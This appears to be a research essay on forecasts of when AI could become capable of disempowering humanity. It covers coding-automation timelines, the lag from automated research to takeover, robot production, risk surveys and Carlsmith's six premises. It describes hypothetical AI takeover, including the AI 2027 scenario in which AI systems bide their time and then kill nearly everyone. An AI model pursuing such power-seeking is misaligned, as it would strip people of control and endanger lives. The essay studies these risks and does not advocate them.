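Only Ord's row gives a date for takeover capability. The others give dates for conditions that would make a takeover easier but might not be necessary for one. Greenblatt's dates account for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive government action to slow AI down, an omission he says may be a mistake. Ord, Cotra and Lee attach no such condition to their figures.

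### The AI Futures Project's coding forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, publishes regular forecasts of an earlier milestone that it calls Automated Coder. AI reaches this milestone when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. According to Ord's essay, Kokotajlo's most likely year for this second milestone is 2028, but he sees only a 27 percent chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 percent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

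These dates have moved in both directions. When the group began work on its scenario *AI 2027* in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2027, but it was later by the time the scenario came out in April 2025. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder was late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI was getting better at long programming tasks faster than either had expected. Their medians for expert-level AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

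*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reported that the group's views had changed more because of better modelling of how AI automates research than because of new evidence.

The group's next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved the dates slightly earlier again and introduced a new method. It starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no effect, so the method takes uplift minus 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when Automated Coder arrives:

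log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings

At 5 months each, that takes about 21 months, which gives a date in the spring of 2028.

The estimated wait depends heavily on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found values between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees put it at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, the wait is 44 months at an uplift of 1.04 and 13 months at an uplift of 4.

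The group also extrapolates from AI companies' revenue and from the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three, and the update acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed their existing beliefs. Kokotajlo also chose a doubling time partly as a concession to the views of Lifland and Greenblatt, so agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. A third member of the group thought the model's forecast was overconfident, and lowered its 70 percent chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent.

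All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group adopted this assumption only in its latest update, after discovering that its members had been making different ones. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) had set similar conditions in *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, excluding wars, pandemics, deliberate slowdowns and serious supply disruptions. Anyone who thinks such events are likely would expect later dates than these.

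### The takeover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* tells a story that ends with an AI takeover in 2030, but that year is nobody's median estimate. In the story, AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. In 2028, robots begin building more robots. By 2030, AI systems control almost everything in practice, and they kill nearly everyone.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says he and his coauthors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be. Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true. For example, they had to give the AI particular goals, which Lifland recalls thinking were only about 10 or 20 percent likely. All of them saw 2027 as close to the most likely single year for AI to take over human work, but the most likely year comes well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. The scenario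 also has a second ending, in which the leading company slows down and its AI turns out to be aligned.

In one branch of the story, AI takes over in 2030, but it could probably have done so earlier. Lifland says the AI systems are in no rush and wait until they are almost certain to survive without people.

### From automated research to a date for disempowerment

A common way to get from these forecasts to a disempowerment date is to start with the date when AI automates AI research and add a lag:

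*T*(disempowerment-capable) = *T*(automated research) + lag

During the lag, automated research has to produce the abilities that a takeover requires, and the AI may have to obtain weapons, factories or computers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours that predates his 2026 forecasts, Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that AI capable of largely automating an AI company would exist within four years, and 50 percent within eight. He thought takeover would become plausible "pretty quickly" afterwards. If the lag is that short, the date when takeover becomes plausible depends almost entirely on when research is automated.

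Suppose a forecaster is less sure about the lag. They think that AI will automate research in 2, 5 or 12 years, each equally likely, and that the lag will be 1, 2 or 8 years, also equally likely. The medians are 5 years and 2 years, so it is tempting to say that the median for disempowerment-capable AI is 7 years away. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely totals:

| | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 2 years | Lag of 8 years |
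|---|---|---|---|
| Research automated in 2 years | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Research automated in 5 years | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Research automated in 12 years | 13 | 14 | 20 |

The totals, in order, are 3, 4, 6, 7, 10, 13, 13, 14 and 20 years, so the median is 10. Counting from the end of 2026, the forecaster should give 2036 as the median estimate, with a range from 2029 to 2046. Adding the medians of the two steps would have given 2033, which is too early because a long delay at either step is enough to make the total long.

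Subtracting medians causes the opposite mistake. In the example, the median for disempowerment-capable AI is 5 years after the median for automated research, but the median lag is only 2 years. The same effect appears in Greenblatt's actual forecasts. His median for AI that outperforms top experts is about 3.5 years after his median for parity in AI research, but if research parity arrives before 2035, he expects the wait between the two to be only about 1.75 years.

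The two steps are probably not independent. If research is easy to automate, the remaining problems may be easy too, and Greenblatt expects early automation to bring faster progress afterwards. If shorter waits for automation always came with shorter lags, the only possible totals in the example would be 3, 7 and 20 years, and the median would be 7 after all. The forecaster's answer therefore depends on how closely the steps are related, even if they are sure about each step separately.

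A government response would delay the point at which AI could disempower humanity. If there is a one-in-three chance that governments will add 10 years, whichever of the nine outcomes would otherwise have happened, the median rises from 10 years to 13. A forecast that assumes the fastest feasible progress omits this possible delay.

### How much automated research would speed up AI

Suppose that when AI automates AI research, it is still ten years of progress, at the old pace, from being able to take over. If automation doubles the pace, AI will reach that point in five years. If it makes progress twenty times as fast, AI will reach it in six months. Forecasters disagree about the size of this speedup more than about almost anything else in these forecasts.

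One view is that AI progress will be fast because AI will automate AI research. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* divides this process into four stages. AI first matches the best human coders in AI research, then matches the best human AI researchers, then becomes vastly better than any of them at research, and finally becomes superintelligent at everything. Because the AI at each stage does the work that leads to the next, the forecast has AI going from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

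The main reason for doubt is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI was using about half its computing power for experiments. A million AI researchers would have to share that computing power, so they could speed up research only by running experiments that use less of it or choosing better ones. AI companies also have to train new models before they can benefit from a new method. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its model in 2026, very fast progress became less likely.

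Choosing good experiments has been one of AI's weaknesses. In early 2026, Greenblatt set a team of AI agents to work on two very large software projects, and on each they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. On a hard AI research problem, the same system made about as much progress as a person would in a few days to a little over a week. It spent most of its time on small adjustments because it was bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue. This weakness may already be disappearing. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which a later model, Claude Opus 5, judged research about as well as human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

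Ord told Wiblin that whether an intelligence explosion happens depends largely on what kind of work AI research is. AI can probably make progress very quickly if the work is mainly making small changes and keeping the ones that help. But progress may instead depend on rare creative ideas, which AI has not yet shown it can produce. Ord thinks an intelligence explosion probably won't happen but is a credible possibility.

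### How long physical production would take

Cotra and Lee's forecasts of self-sufficient AI differ by about 40 years, mostly because they disagree about machines in the physical world. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype of a truly human-like robot to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable ones, and he doesn't think the prototype exists yet. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose simple wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. The robots worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though, as far as he knows, they needed no major breakthrough.

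Cotra thinks software limits today's humanoid robots more than their bodies do, so better AI would make existing robots useful. She also asked whether it would be right to extrapolate if production of good robots doubled every year. If companies made 10,000 in the first year, they would need a little over 13 years at that rate to make 100 million in total, or about 7 years if production doubled every six months.

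Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* gives reasons for caution about such calculations. Doubling production is much easier at a few hundred robots than at 500,000, and most current buyers want humanoid robots for research or marketing because the robots can't yet do much useful work. But humanoid production is growing faster than production of many other products did at a similar stage, and manufacturers have barely begun to invest in automated production lines.

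Lee's evidence is a good reason to doubt that AI will be self-sufficient soon, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could take over soon, because some routes to a takeover don't require hundreds of millions of robots. Greenblatt describes one in which the United States and China each build a robot army for fear of the other, and the AI systems running both armies then turn on people. Cotra also allows that superintelligent AI might develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology instead of robots, though she and Lee disagree about how quickly anyone could invent them.

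The physical work may also start before AI has automated research. Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes that companies will automate factories and software at the same time. Suppose that AI automates research in 5 years and needs another 2 to gain the abilities for a takeover, while building the necessary factories takes 12 years from today. If the factories can be built in parallel, AI would have both the abilities and the factories in 12 years, rather than the 19 a forecaster would get by adding all three numbers.

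### The slower view

Erdil takes the slower view, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, although he has moved his dates earlier since 2023. If AI could disempower humanity only after that automation, his median for such AI could not be earlier than 2045. But his forecast covers a wide range of years. Ord's essay for Forethought compares the 2023 forecasts of Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo, which overlap a good deal despite their very different medians. A government that planned only for the 2040s would therefore ignore earlier dates that Erdil also considered credible.

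The blogger Scott Alexander gives some reasons why the wait could be long in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. AI might become harder to improve near the top of the human range, where there is less material to learn from, and the notes that models write for themselves might be a poor substitute for memory. Alexander also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028. Greenblatt, whose dates are much earlier than Erdil's, likewise expects the growth of computing power to start slowing within about three years. If it slows before AI has automated research, that automation could be delayed by many years, along with every later milestone.

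Ord adds a delay after superintelligence arrives. He compares a new superintelligent system to an exceptionally bright graduate, who could get any entry-level job but would not be made chief executive of Apple. He guesses that the system would need six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. More copies could pool their experience, but they would still have to wait for events to happen before learning from them.

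That argument is strong on how fast AI will transform the economy, but it applies only partly to takeover. A takeover that relied on political influence would need the kind of experience Ord has in mind, but one that relied on hacking or new weapons might need much less, because AI could practise most of the necessary skills in a laboratory.

### How far to trust these dates

Over the past few years, forecasters have mostly moved their dates earlier. The policy researcher Helen Toner has pointed out that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant something like 10 to 20 years. Many people who expect a long wait for human-level AI now give that same range. In Grace and colleagues' surveys, the wait that AI researchers expected shrank by about 30 percent between 2022 and 2023, though individual answers varied widely. Over five years, the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for the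 wait until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. Even if that change was justified, the earlier figure would have been a poor basis for a ten-year plan.

Greenblatt underestimated AI too. He had expected AI to handle software tasks about 4 times as long as those in METR's tests if the results were cheap and easy to check, but the true figure seems to be about 20 times. In early 2026, he roughly doubled his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15 percent to a little under 30 percent. He warns that his numbers are unstable, and he had moved back towards later dates in the week before he published them.

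This record is a reason to move slow forecasts of automated research earlier, but not all forecasts. The AI Futures Project estimates in its latest update that AI has progressed at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, so forecasters who expected very fast progress somewhat overestimated it. These comparisons also cover only AI progress so far. They are little help in judging how well anyone can predict the lag between automated research and a takeover, since nobody has yet seen one.

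*AI 2027* was less accurate about politics than about technology. Its authors consider its section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. They had expected the Chinese government to combine the country's AI projects and make computing power a high priority in mid-2026, but they think this has not happened. Their largest numerical error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI. Errors about political and public responses matter even more when estimating a date for disempowerment, because that date depends on future defences as well as on AI.

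## What forecasts of catastrophe imply about capability

Thousands of people have estimated how likely AI is to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their answers contain some information about capability, because they depend on both the chance that AI becomes capable of a takeover and the chance that it then carries one out. A forecaster has to separate the two to estimate capability.

### From takeover back to capability

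A takeover by 2050 requires four things by that date. AI capable of it has to exist, it has to get an opportunity, it has to make an attempt, and the attempt has to succeed. The chance of a takeover is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(takeover) = P(capability) × P(opportunity | capability) × P(attempt | capability, opportunity) × P(success | capability, opportunity, attempt)

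None of the last three factors can be greater than 1, so

P(capability) ≥ P(takeover)

Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to takeover by 2050 must therefore give at least a 10 percent chance to capability by 2050. That alone says little, since any figure from 10 to 100 percent would be consistent with it. But suppose the same person thinks that if AI becomes capable of takeover by 2050, there is a 20 percent chance that it will take over by then. That 20 percent is the product of the last three factors, so

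P(capability) = P(takeover) ÷ P(takeover | capability) = 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50

Their answers therefore imply a median date of 2050 for the capability, even if nobody has asked them for one. If they had answered 5 percent instead of 20, the same division would give a 200 percent chance of capability, which would show that their answers contradict each other.

The 20 percent is hard to estimate without already having a view about when AI will become capable of takeover. Suppose the chance of takeover is 2 percent in each year after that. If the capability arrives in 2030, the chance of takeover by 2050 is about 33 percent. If it arrives in 2045, the chance is about 10 percent.

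The bound also depends on how capability is defined. If capability means a decisive strategic advantage, an attempt would succeed by definition, so the last factor is 1. If it means at least a 25 percent chance of success, the bound is only approximate, because an AI with a 15 percent chance might try anyway and win, and a takeover would then have happened without any takeover-capable AI.

### How gradual disempowerment breaks the bound

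Most surveys ask about extinction or disempowerment in general, which could happen through a gradual loss of human influence as well as through a takeover. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of permanent disempowerment by 2050, with six of the ten percentage points coming from takeover and four from gradual disempowerment in a world where no AI could have taken over. The chance that an AI is capable of takeover must then be at least 6 percent. With the same 20 percent chance of takeover given capability, the chance of capability is 30 percent, instead of the 50 percent it would be if all ten points came from takeover. If all ten came from gradual disempowerment, we could infer nothing about takeover capability from the forecast.

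AI could also contribute to human extinction without being able to take over, for example if terrorists used it to design a disease that killed everyone. A survey answer therefore gives a minimum probability that AI will be able to take over only after the forecaster has subtracted the probability of every route that doesn't require that ability.

### The researcher survey of 2023

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions of the question.

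| Cause of the outcome | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

About 95 percent of respondents answered one of these three questions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, though some readers thought only a few had. A bigger worry is that only 15 percent of the researchers invited took part in the survey.

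Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet respondents who saw the narrower question gave higher estimates. People evidently don't apply the rule behind the bound consistently, even in a simpler case than that of takeover and capability. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how researchers asked.

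Only the third version has a deadline. Taken at face value, its median implies at least a 5 percent chance of disempowerment-capable AI within a century, if gradual routes are set aside. The respondents probably thought powerful AI was much more likely than that. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans within 30 years of machines being able to do every task. Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven possible traits of AI systems in 2043 that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. The low figures for catastrophe may therefore reflect doubt that AI would attempt a takeover more than doubt that it could succeed.

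### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters, who have a record of accurately predicting shorter-term events, and experts on AI and other global risks. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams for four months and could win prizes for persuasive explanations. They finished a month before ChatGPT's release, so their forecasts are now mainly of historical interest.

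*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 percent, while the median superforecaster put it at 1 percent. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about other subjects, but they disagreed much less about its abilities than about its dangers. For example, superforecasters gave a 75 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2100 that AGI existed, and experts gave 85 percent.

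A survey after the tournament contained another contradiction. Twenty-three AI experts gave a median chance of 15 percent that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070. Their median for such growth by 2100 was only 5 percent, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

### Newer surveys

Forecasters can partly avoid the problem of unknown capability by answering conditional questions. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The panel gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, with AI as a capable assistant, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

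| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert thinks there is a 90 percent chance that AI will not cause such a catastrophe this century, even if it equals the best humans by 2030. A low forecast of catastrophe is therefore poor evidence that the forecaster expects weak AI. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act before so many people died.

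However, the question measures deaths rather than control. It would exclude an AI takeover that killed no one, and it might include a war that people started with AI weapons. The published summary reports no forecast of disempowerment itself.

Forecasts of catastrophe can depend more on who answers than on what they know about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of Grace and colleagues' first question to the audience at a Harvard event. The average answer before the event was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' average. However, the audience had chosen to attend an event about the risk, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that even among AI experts, many had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

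*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models answered the researchers' question. The middle 90 percent of the models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they have probably learned from published surveys, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88 percent of their answers, but that category does not separate an AI's ability to take over from its willingness to try.

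If every respondent obeys the bound, the group's median for capability will be at least as high as its median for takeover. But dividing one median by the other can give a badly wrong answer, as these three invented respondents show.

| Respondent | Capability | Takeover, given capability | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Dividing the median for takeover (18 percent) by the median for takeover given capability (20 percent) would put the chance of capability at 90 percent, but the actual median for capability is 40 percent. To work out what the group believes about capability from the takeover questions, researchers would need each person's answers to both.

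### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report is the best-known attempt to break the risk into steps. He estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of humanity's potential. He assigned a probability to each of six premises, assuming in each case that the earlier premises were true.

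Two other sets of answers show how much people can disagree about the same steps. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* describes the answers of superforecasters who reviewed the report, and *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives Nate Soares's off-the-cuff numbers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
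| People can build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5% | 95% |
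| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** | **69%** |

None of Carlsmith's premises gives the chance that AI will be able to take over by 2070. The first is about AI that outperforms people at some important tasks, but such AI might still lose a conflict with them. The fifth depends on how people respond once the damage has begun, as well as on AI's abilities. His probabilities for the first five premises multiply to a 5.4 percent chance of disempowerment, so the chance that AI will be able to take over must be at least that high. If a takeover requires AI of the kind in the first premise, the chance can be at most 65 percent. His forecast therefore leaves a range of about 60 percentage points.

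In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe to more than 10 percent, which also raised the implied minimum probability that AI will be capable of disempowering humanity. He had warned from the start that his numbers were unstable. Optimistic and pessimistic inputs gave results from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

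The sixth premise is partly a moral judgement. The superforecasters put the chance that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe below 50%. Inferring a minimum for capability from their forecast of catastrophe would therefore leave out every takeover they expected to turn out well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Soares argued that Carlsmith's method produces low answers almost regardless of the subject. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each step a probability near one half. Multiplying six such probabilities gives 1.6 percent, while multiplying three gives 12.5 percent, so the answer depends heavily on how many steps the author happens to list.

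*The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives two other reasons why chains can mislead. First, people may not adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have come true. In Carlsmith's chain, a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage is probably one where safety has proved difficult and governments have responded badly, so full disempowerment is more likely there than it looks from today. Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to this point and had considered changing his fifth number because of it. Second, people often forget other routes to the same result.

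The superforecasters' median probability that all six premises are true was 1 percent, five times the product of their median answers for the separate premises. This gap fits the criticism, but it may not come from the fallacy, because the medians for the separate premises don't have to multiply to the median for the whole chain.

Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to happen, and that nobody should put much probability on, for example, being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. He also rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and still got about 5 percent. This fairly answers the complaint about the number of steps, although he admitted he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

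A better check is to write a chain of conditions for survival as well. In Soares's example, humanity survives only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, the alignment problem is easy and the research community is competent. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent for these conditions gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith objected that people might survive without all three. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland worried that people underestimate the risk when they ask how a catastrophe might happen rather than how humanity might reach lasting safety.

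*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite mistake, which can come from listing many routes to catastrophe. Someone who lists ten separate routes and gives each 5 percent, when the right figure is 1 percent, will arrive at 50 percent instead of 10. A minimum for capability based on such a forecast would be too high, while one based on an overlong chain of steps would be correct but lower than necessary.

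Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, also points out that chains about AI takeover tend to leave out gradual disempowerment. This omission makes them incomplete as forecasts of catastrophe but more useful for estimating takeover capability, because readers don't have to subtract the probability of gradual disempowerment.

### Same date, different danger

Two people can agree about when AI will be able to take over but disagree greatly about whether it will, or the reverse. The table gives four invented forecasts for 2050.

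| Forecaster | Capability | Opportunity | Attempt | Success | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 26% |
| Ben | 60% | 50% | 5% | 50% | 0.75% |
| Carla | 10% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 5% |
| Dev | 90% | 70% | 10% | 80% | 5% |

Ana and Ben think AI is equally likely to become capable of a takeover, but Ana's estimate of the chance that a takeover happens is about 35 times Ben's. Carla and Dev would give the same answer in a survey about takeover, but for different reasons. Carla is reassured because she doubts that AI will be able to take over by 2050, and Dev because he doubts that it will try. If a company announced a system capable of takeover tomorrow, Carla's estimate would jump to about 50 percent and Dev's would hardly change.

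In 2023, 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it spent eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was 20 percent. Yet both groups thought AI would probably outperform people's thinking in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave this a 90 percent chance, and the concerned group 88 percent.

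The two groups agreed about that ability milestone but disagreed about power. When asked what year AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group gave a median of 2045 and the sceptics gave 2450. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything and whether killing everyone would remain difficult, as well as about AI's goals and society's response. Their forecasts of catastrophe therefore differed partly because they disagreed about capability, which their answers to the question about economic fields had not shown.

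Grace and colleagues' surveys come closer to the case of Carla and Dev. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' forecast for when machines could do every task moved thirteen years earlier. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5 percent from AI advances in general and 10 percent from loss of control. Neither of the questions about risk had a deadline, so respondents could expect the technology sooner without changing their estimates of the danger.
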